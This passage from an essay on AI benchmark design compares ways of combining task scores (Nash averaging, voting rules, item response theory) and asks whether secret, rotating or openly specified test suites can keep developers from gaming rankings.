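Adding the second board game no longer helps X, and adding summarising no longer helps Y. But the very hard task gets all the weight, compared with a quarter in a plain average, because the task player can always get a lower score by choosing it. X's developers could therefore win by finding one task that both systems do badly but X does slightly better. Rescaling each task by the best and worst scores on it, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for Atari, would limit this trick.

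Nash averaging handles exact copies correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate this with systems that play against each other, so both players in the imaginary game choose systems. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. They score results by the logarithm of the odds, which makes each win worth 4.6 and each loss −4.6. All three systems average zero, as they should.

Now someone enters a second copy of C. A loses to both copies, so its plain average falls to (4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15, counting its match against itself as zero. B beats both copies, so its average rises to +1.15 and it appears to be the best system, although it has not changed. Nash averaging gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits the last third between the two copies of C, so every system still averages zero.

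### Humans tied for first at Atari

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting humans as one agent. Humans tied for first with the best programs. The paper suggests that programs had seemed better than humans only because the suite had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested human skills.

The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. In equilibrium, every system in the system player's mixture has the same average, because the player would drop any system that did worse. Humans therefore only had to get into the mixture to tie for first, and they could do that by being much better at a few games that the programs found hard. The result is also out of date. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on Atari in 2020, and a program that beats humans at every game will have a higher average than they do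 under any weights.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which systems and tasks someone supplies, and that a difference between two tasks has no effect unless it affects how those systems perform. For instance, if Y's coding score rises from 55 to 65, the 1/7 of the weight on translation moves to chess, and X's Nash average rises from 57.1 to 64.3 even though only Y has improved.

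The weights can also jump. Suppose one system beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third narrowly beats the first. All three have a Nash average of zero. In an example from the paper, the first system gradually gets stronger, but the averages stay at zero until the third system stops beating it. The first system then gets all the weight, and the second system's rating drops at once from 0 to −1.5. Plain averages would have changed smoothly.

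The third limit is that users lose control of the weights, and they may have good reasons to disagree with the game's weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) makes this its main objection to ignoring copies of tasks. A designer might include five coding tasks because coding matters most to users, but a method that treats five similar tasks as one removes the extra weight. The paper also objects that Nash averaging can leave out most of the available tasks, as it left out chess for X and Y.

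This seems right, but adding copies is a poor way to express importance, because readers can't tell a deliberate copy from an accidental one. A designer could publish a weight for each broad category and let a formula divide it among the tasks inside. That would keep accidental copies from mattering while keeping the value judgement visible. Someone would still have to draw the boundaries between categories.

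### Rewarding tasks that separate models

Nash averaging works only for two players with directly opposed aims. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone invariance to games with more players and more varied aims. To rate language models, it uses three players. Two choose models, and each wants its model to outscore the other's. The third chooses a task, and its payoff is the gap between the two models' scores, so it looks for tasks that separate them.

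The method searches for a joint plan, which assigns a probability to each combination of the players' choices, under which no player would gain by switching to one fixed choice. Many plans usually qualify, so the method picks one that makes the largest gain from switching as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the step for the remaining choices. A model's rating is the amount a player would gain by always choosing it instead of following the plan, which is never more than zero. Adding a copy of a model changes nothing, because the copy only repeats a condition that the plan already meets.

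Marris and colleagues tried this on August 2024 scores for the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a language-model benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each had a different strength, such as writing code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. They argue that nobody can rank such models without further assumptions, so it is better to group them. Grouping is an honest way to report that different tasks favour different models, but a buyer who can afford only one model still has to decide which strength matters most.

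The designer still has to choose how to reward the task player. Marris and colleagues chose to reward it for separating models, which puts discrimination between models ahead of importance, as Hudson's formula for choosing benchmarks also does. The task player would get no reward for a safety check that every model passes. Haupt and colleagues' welfare-based weights do account for importance, but only because someone specifies it.

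A simulation by Marris and colleagues provides some evidence that such ratings can guide development. They started with eight random strategies for each player in a simple game, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the strategies closer to equilibrium when the players' interests were directly opposed, but only deviation ratings seem to have done so when they weren't. However, the researchers measured success by closeness to equilibrium, which is also the goal of the ratings, and a developer who wants a more useful assistant has no comparable measure.

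### Treating tasks as voters

These game-based methods compare the sizes of scores on different tasks, which makes little sense if one task is scored in seconds and another in points. Voting avoids the problem by using only the ranking of the models on each task. In Zhang and Hardt's analogy, the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

Someone still has to choose the voting rule, and reasonable rules can give different results. Lanctot and colleagues imagine A, B and C competing in a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. In the results they give, C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C wins under a rule that picks whoever beats every rival head to head. If competitors instead get two points for coming first in an event and one for coming second, A and C tie with six points each.

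The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can have every property one might want. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and the tasks may rank the models in any way at all. Then no rule that turns these rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
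- The overall order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on any other model.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.

Benchmarks that rank models by win rate, or how often each model beats the others, fail the condition about other models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, the models rank 1, 2, 3 on four tasks; 2, 3, 1 on three tasks; and 3, 1, 2 on the other two. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and tie for first, ahead of model 3 with 7.

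A fourth model then joins, but the original three keep the same order on every task. Model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 takes the lead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives 17 for model 1, which doesn't affect the result.) Model 2's developer could therefore win by submitting a second, weaker model.

A plain average of raw scores avoids this, since adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. It has a different weakness, which Zhang and Hardt measured by supposing that someone replaces part of a task's answer key with random answers. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but moves their scores closer together. If a share α of the original answers remains, each score s becomes αs plus the same constant for every model. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by α.

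They then searched for the changes that would disturb the overall ranking most, allowing 99% or more of a task's answers to be random. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks often disagreed, 54% of pairs among the top 100 models could change order. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly agreed, only 11% and 12% could. Across the benchmarks that average task scores, the correlation between task disagreement and ranking instability was 0.96.

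Zhang and Hardt call this a trade-off between diversity and stability. Part of it is arithmetic, because weights can't change a ranking if all the tasks agree. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the worst case, and a designer wouldn't randomise 99% of an answer key by accident. But designers do choose weights, and the results suggest that if a suite covers very different abilities, some reasonable choice of weights will change its ranking. A designer can get a stable ranking by including only tasks that agree, but a single task would then give nearly the same ranking.

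### How often does Arrow's problem arise?

Arrow's theorem allows tasks to disagree in any way, but real results may be more orderly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked at results for 57 MMLU subjects, using six metrics rather than tasks as the voters. Four of the metrics are versions of accuracy, and the other two are running time and output length.

They compared models by majority vote, so that one model beats another if it does better on more of the metrics. This satisfies the condition about other models, but the results can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model loses to one of the others by two metrics to one, so there is no winner.

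Such circles can't occur if the number of metrics is odd and the models can be ordered, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has a single peak and falls away on either side. For some combinations of models and metrics, these conditions held for all 57 subjects. Overall, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

This means Arrow's theorem doesn't make all aggregation hopeless, but the method worked best when the metrics were similar. Rankings were always consistent with three versions of accuracy, but only 81% were consistent with one version of accuracy plus time and length. On a different collection of 80 datasets, only 40 gave a consistent ranking, although another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for circles in the ranking first and publishing a shortlist if there is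 no clear winner. They also describe the choice of models and metrics as part of a benchmark's design, so the designer still has to make that choice.

Majority voting is also easier to rig than win rate by training on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues also ran their calculation for more than 4,500 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks. To reach first place, the median model needed training on 12 tasks under majority voting, 13 under a plain average and 22 under win rate. Twelve tasks are enough under majority voting because a model that comes first on half the tasks can't lose a vote to any other model.

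The voting rule that best resists training on the tasks also lets a developer change the results by submitting a weak extra model. Majority voting is better at resisting extra models but worse at resisting training on the tasks, so a designer who picks a voting rule is also deciding which kind of manipulation to worry about.

### Fitting one ability to many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another approach, based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It doesn't average the scores. It assumes that each system has one underlying ability and looks for the values that best explain all the scores together. Exam designers have long used similar models, under the name item response theory. In the notation of the earlier formula for general ability, the predicted score of system x on test i is

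ẑᵢ(x) = σ(aᵢ(g(x) − bᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here g(x) is the system's ability, bᵢ is the test's difficulty, and the slope aᵢ is how sharply the test separates systems near that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

The main advantage is that systems don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A system with an ability of 2 should score about 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If one developer reports only 88% on the easy test and another only 27% on the hard one, the fitted scale rates their systems equally, while comparing the raw scores would make the first system look far better. Estimating the difficulties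 still requires systems that took both tests, or a chain of other tests that connects them.

A fitted scale also adjusts for saturation without anyone retiring a test. In a fit that minimises squared errors, a test has the most influence on a system's rating when the system scores near 50%. At 99%, a test with the same slope has about a twenty-fifth as much influence. This weighting is sensible for estimating ability, but it again depends on how well a test separates systems, not on how much anyone cares about the result.

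Copies of a test still affect the result. Suppose a system scores 80% on coding and 40% on mathematics, and both tests have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The best-fitting single ability is about 0.41, which predicts 60% on each test. If someone adds a copy of the coding test, the best-fitting ability rises to 0.69, which predicts 67%. So a simple fit like this lacks clone invariance, and whoever assembles the tests can still influence the estimated ability by choosing what to include.

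The larger assumption is that the model also holds for tests nobody included. If g(x) is higher than g(y) and all the slopes are positive, the model predicts that x will beat y on every test, including ones that don't exist yet. The strong general factor in existing scores makes this a reasonable first guess, especially for systems far apart in ability, but it is a much worse guess for systems that developers have tuned for different purposes.

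When Y's developers moved effort from summarising to coding, for example, Y got worse at summarising. A scale fitted only to chess, translation and coding would still give Y a higher ability than before, so it would predict that Y had improved at summarising. But unlike a plain average, the fitted scale makes a definite prediction about the missing task, so testing Y on summarising would show that the prediction is wrong.

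## Can secrecy, rotation or open procedures keep a suite honest?

A suite can include only the tasks its organisers think of, and some important ones may never occur to them. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that keeping the suite secret can sometimes get developers to work on those tasks too.

Their model has an evaluator, who wants systems that do well on everything society needs, and a developer, who wants a high score. Each knows about only some of the tasks that matter. The developer may know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't, perhaps from its own unpublished safety tests. The evaluator announces how it will pick and score tasks, the developer builds a system, and then the evaluator runs the test.

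If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds whatever scores best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.3) that this can't guarantee the best result for society unless the list is complete. The proof supposes that a system without the top score is extremely good at an important task missing from the list. Society would be better off with that system, but the developer has no reason to build it.

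The theorem shows only that such a missing task is possible. If a single general ability determined performance on every task, the system that did best on the listed tasks would probably be the best at other tasks too.

### Drawing one task from a hidden list

Suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret, draws one task at random and scores the system on that task alone. The developer does best by maximising its average score across possible tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to be drawn. If Y's developers think chess, translation, coding and summarising are equally likely, they will work on all four, even if summarising isn't on the list.

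The random draw wouldn't achieve this without secrecy. If the developers knew the list contained only chess, translation and coding, their expected score would be the plain average of those three, and they would ignore summarising as before. The method relies on developers overestimating what the evaluator can test.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can turn out:

loss ≤ 4B·TV(μ, π̃)

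The loss is how much worse the developer's system is for society than the best possible system. μ lists how much each task matters to society, and π̃ lists the developer's estimate of how likely each task is to come up. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two lists are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on any one task, so the loss cannot exceed B.

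Secrecy is therefore sure to work only if the developer's guess about the test closely resembles what society needs. Suppose the four tasks matter equally, but Y's developers have worked out that summarising won't be tested and think the other three are equally likely. The distance is then 1/4 and the limit is B, which rules nothing out. A slightly more careful proof would reduce the limit's factor of 4 to 2, but that would still allow a loss of B/2.

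Developers can also guess a lot about a secret suite, because they know that most tests have to be cheap to run and that a program usually has to check the answers. If they conclude that no hidden task involves open-ended research, secrecy gives them no reason to make their systems better at it.

### How quickly the secret leaks

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator draws one of the original three tasks, X wins on chess or coding and Y wins on translation. Averaging scores over k tasks reduces the variance to about 1/k of the single-task variance, provided the list is long, but each evaluation then reveals more of the list to developers.

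For repeated tests, the limit becomes

loss ≤ 4Bm/(m + |F|)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and |F| is the number of possible tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals 10 per round. After 10 rounds, the limit is 400/1,100 of B, or about 0.36B. After about 33 rounds it reaches B, the largest possible loss, and says nothing more. A leaderboard with weekly tests would get there in under eight months.

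This is an upper limit on the loss, not a forecast. It assumes that the developer starts with a guess that matches society's needs and trusts that guess as much as it would evidence from 1,000 revealed tasks. If the developer trusted the guess only as much as evidence from 100 revealed tasks, the limit would reach B by the fourth round.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game, using 48 AI models' answers to the 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro. They reduced the answers to eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, and four of the eight skills appeared in none of the 90. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

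However many tasks the evaluator published, the developer's system stayed well short of the best result for society. When the test was secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to that result. A developer who knew about fewer skills did worse.

Leakage did little damage by comparison. The loss stays at or below about 0.006 in the runs that Truong and colleagues plot round by round, although their totals for other settings imply averages of up to about 0.04. The systems' value to society in the one-round simulation ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55. So what the developer knows at the start seems to matter more than what leaks later. But the simulated developer did exactly what the theory assumes, so we don't know whether a real company would respond to a secret suite by working more broadly.

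### Finding the missing tasks

Secrecy also gives the evaluator time to improve the list. Truong and colleagues suppose that the evaluator finds a gap each round and moves a share ρ of the total weight to tasks near it. If ρ is 10%, the part of the limit due to the original bias falls to 35% of its starting value after ten rounds and to 12% after twenty. Some error remains unless the corrections match what society needs.

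User complaints are one way to find gaps, though the biggest gaps may not produce the most complaints. They would if users came across every kind of task equally often and were more likely to complain the worse the system did, but those are generous assumptions. Users with rare but serious needs will seldom complain, and the people a system harms may not be its users.

The evaluator could also ask developers what it is missing, but they may not tell it everything. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) show in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, using a model of contracts, that people under evaluation prefer to reveal measures that distinguish the hardest tasks from the rest and to conceal measures that distinguish the easiest.

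Even when evaluators know what a suite is missing, adding it takes work. HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

Truong and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks to use per round. With 1,000 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the result is about two. Few buyers would trust a ranking based on two tasks. The formula is probably too cautious, because it uses the worst-case limit on the loss in place of the actual loss.

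### Who can criticise a secret test?

Keeping a task suite secret from developers also hides it from the people best placed to identify its flaws. If a secret medical suite contained nothing about drug interactions, for example, pharmacists couldn't point that out.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by several of the same researchers, proposes keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. One example is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Few AI suites have a comparable outcome to check their scores against.

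This is a good compromise for individual questions. But the paper treats the rule for combining scores as content, so organisers could hide the weights too. Critics need to see the weights most, because they determine how much each ability counts.

An organiser can make the weights unpredictable while hiding less. The paper describes an economic model in which the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and later picks one at random. Suppose two tasks will count either 70% and 30% or 30% and 70%. A specialised system that scores 90 and 30 gets either 72 or 48, while an all-rounder that scores 60 on both always gets 60. Both systems average 60, so a developer who dislikes risk will build the all-rounder, though one who cares only about coming first might prefer the gamble. Because both sets of weights are announced, critics can object to them before anyone runs the test.

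### Who should hold the questions?

It matters who keeps the tasks secret, because an institution that designs an evaluation has its own aims, as Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Strategic Evaluation: Subjects, Evaluators, and Society*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition systems on images that it often keeps private even after the test. It has no commercial stake in the results, and it publishes its protocols as well as reports on demographic bias. Scale AI also runs private tests for its SEAL leaderboards, but it sells training data to some of the developers it ranks.

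In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini simulated what could go wrong even if such a company acts in good faith. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the expert staff of two companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both models' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the one trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time.

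The judges clearly had different preferences, and switching judges turned a near tie into a clear win. Bansal and Maini also calculate a separate bias for each judge, but these results can't support those estimates because they depend on how good the two models really were. If the models were equally good, only Claude was biased. If the Claude-trained model really deserved to win 61% of the time, only GPT-4o was. Human experts might also differ more or less than two AI judges do.

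Bansal and Maini recommend that private evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to the developers they rank. This takes little effort, and Epoch AI now links to such a statement from its FrontierMath page. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a score, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that a private test stays useful only as long as its owner chooses to maintain it.

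Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, about a year and a half after the benchmark was announced. By contrast, users of the public Terminal-Bench reported dozens of faults within months. More readers would surely have helped FrontierMath, though the comparison is imperfect because research-level mathematics is harder to check than most computer tasks.

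Giving one developer access to a secret test, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI, may be worse than publishing it or hiding it from everyone. In Truong and colleagues' model, a developer who knows the tasks can go back to specialising in them, while its rivals can't.

### Testing without showing the questions

Unlike the SAT's administrators, evaluators of a commercial AI model usually have to send every question to the model's developer, because they reach the model over the internet. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect evaluators' tests.

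Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a possible solution. Google ran a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment where Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the prompts came from private sets held by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

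This removes much of the need to trust the developer with the questions, but evaluators still have to trust the secure environment, which in this pilot was part of Google's own cloud service. It also doesn't help the public judge whether the questions were worth asking.

A test of unsolved problems doesn't need secrecy, because there are no answers to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom published all 68 of their Erdős problems. This protection is temporary, since problems get solved, and by late October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI therefore compares the dates of the solutions with each model's training cutoff. No model it had tested by then had training data recent enough to include a solution.

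### Hiding whole games

Researchers have also tried hiding the task itself, which could catch task specialisation as well as leaked questions. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before they play it, so their programmers can't tune them for that game in advance. But the programmers do know the language used to write the rules. The original version of that language could describe only games without chance or hidden information, so they had no reason to prepare for poker.

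ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea to current AI models. It consists of simple computer games on a coloured grid, and a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for learning such games, 25 of the games are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run and 55 are for a competition.

The organisers' own report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains why hiding the puzzles wasn't enough in two earlier versions of the benchmark. The private puzzles were so similar to the public ones that a developer could get a model to invent more of the same kind, check its solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The report concludes that this probably happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it notes that Gemini 3 used the right ARC colour codes although the prompt never mentioned them. This shows that the model had seen plenty of ARC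 data, but not how much that raised its score.

The report therefore recommends making private tasks unlike any public examples. Developers can still practise on tasks of the same general kind. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, attributed the gain to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

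Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. One poor result is weak evidence of task specialisation, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what data it used. Still, without a second suite, readers would have had much less reason to doubt that the whole gain was general.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the organisers' hidden games by September. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with a special set-up. The benchmark therefore lasted less than nine months before a model achieved a perfect score, though real progress may explain this just as well as practice does.

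Organisers who hide every game still have to decide how much help a system may have, and that choice makes a large difference to scores. ARC Prize's standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran it with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and it scored 38.3%, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet replied that general-purpose settings were acceptable if developers reported them along with the cost, but that software made for the benchmark wasn't.

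### Who designs the generator?

Maintainers can replace a suite's games regularly so that developers never see the next ones in advance. But someone has to write the rules for making new games, and those rules determine which abilities the suite tests.

ARC-AGI-3 limits its games to basic ideas such as objects, shapes, simple physics and characters with goals. It excludes words, numbers and cultural symbols, and people must be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes. These rules are sensible for testing how a system learns without specialist knowledge, but they also prevent any new game from testing whether the system can read a contract.

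The designers have a good check for accidental copies. They consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. A check like this could stop a second board game from doubling the weight of the first without anyone noticing.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) draws on popular games from 15 countries' App Store charts and the Steam games store. The researchers kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. An AI model then looked for games that take only a few minutes, produce a score, can run in a web browser and need little specialist knowledge. Another model wrote new versions of 100 of them, which the researchers improved by playing them and describing the faults. Each game took about half an hour to make, so old ones can be replaced quickly.

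Ying and colleagues offer a suite of popular games as a more human alternative to Legg and Hutter's universal score, which gives most of its weight to environments that no person would build. But selecting tasks by popularity is also a value judgement. People rarely give high ratings to tasks like checking invoices, and the suite's filters also remove poker and games that take hours. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first 100 games are mostly casual, and they want to add longer games and more social reasoning.

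They publish 10% of the games, keep the rest private, and report that the two groups are similar in difficulty. The public games are therefore a useful sample for critics, but also for developers to imitate, which is the weakness the ARC-AGI-3 report describes.

### Publishing the goal and hiding the tasks

Organisers can disclose how much each kind of task counts while keeping the tasks themselves secret. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the loss gets smaller as the developer's expectations get closer to what society needs. An evaluator could therefore announce that summarising will count for 25% without revealing the summarising tasks. Developers would have to believe the announcement, so an outside auditor should be able to check it against the hidden list.

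The announcement should also include a reason for each task and weight. "We already had the data" is an honest reason, and readers would then know not to treat the choice as a judgement of importance. Writing the reasons takes time and invites arguments, some of which the organisers will lose. OpenAI's rules for choosing occupations in GDPval are a partial example. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) describes a checklist of 46 criteria, including whether subject experts helped and whether users can send feedback, and reports large differences in quality among the 24 benchmarks scored. A checklist can show that organisers explained their choices, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the explanation is good.

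Governments are also working on reporting standards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand a result and use it responsibly.

### Letting other people choose

Adjustable weights would stop one organiser's priorities from becoming everybody's. In the original three-task suite, a user who raised translation's weight from 33% to 37% and split the rest equally between the other two tasks would see Y overtake X. Facebook tried something similar in 2021 with Dynaboard, which let users change how much accuracy, speed and other measures counted. But many users will probably keep the default, and detailed scores can help developers overfit to hidden questions. And users can't give any weight to summarising if the suite doesn't test it.

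The people affected by a task suite need a say in which tasks go in. Medicine has an encouraging precedent. Researchers had agreed on a core list of outcomes to measure in trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments. Patients who later joined the discussions pointed out that the list left out fatigue, and researchers went on to recommend measuring it.

AI evaluation has little comparable to this. Haupt and colleagues used workers' preferences to judge the questions in an existing suite, but the workers couldn't add or remove questions. Real participation would be slow and expensive, and organisers would still decide whom to invite and what to do when participants disagreed. Participation seems most worthwhile for suites that regulators use.

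Developers could also announce which results they will report before they have any, so that they can't pick the best five out of 20. The announcement has to come before any private testing, or an outsider has to run the tests. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, although some researchers still report different outcomes from the ones they registered. Kaggle competitions fix their scoring rules in advance, but no leading AI developer seems to commit to a full list of benchmarks before each release. The main drawback is that a useful new test might appear after the announcement, but the developer could report it separately as a late addition.

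Advance commitment doesn't stop a developer from picking tests that it expects to do well on. Using several independent suites makes that harder, as Witness did for Claude Opus 5. This is the most widely tried of these remedies, partly because it needs no agreement between organisers. But it duplicates work and produces conflicting rankings, and developers can still advertise whichever suite they score best on. Independence also requires more than separate owners. If a university and a start-up both test only work that a program can check, their suites will miss many of the same things.
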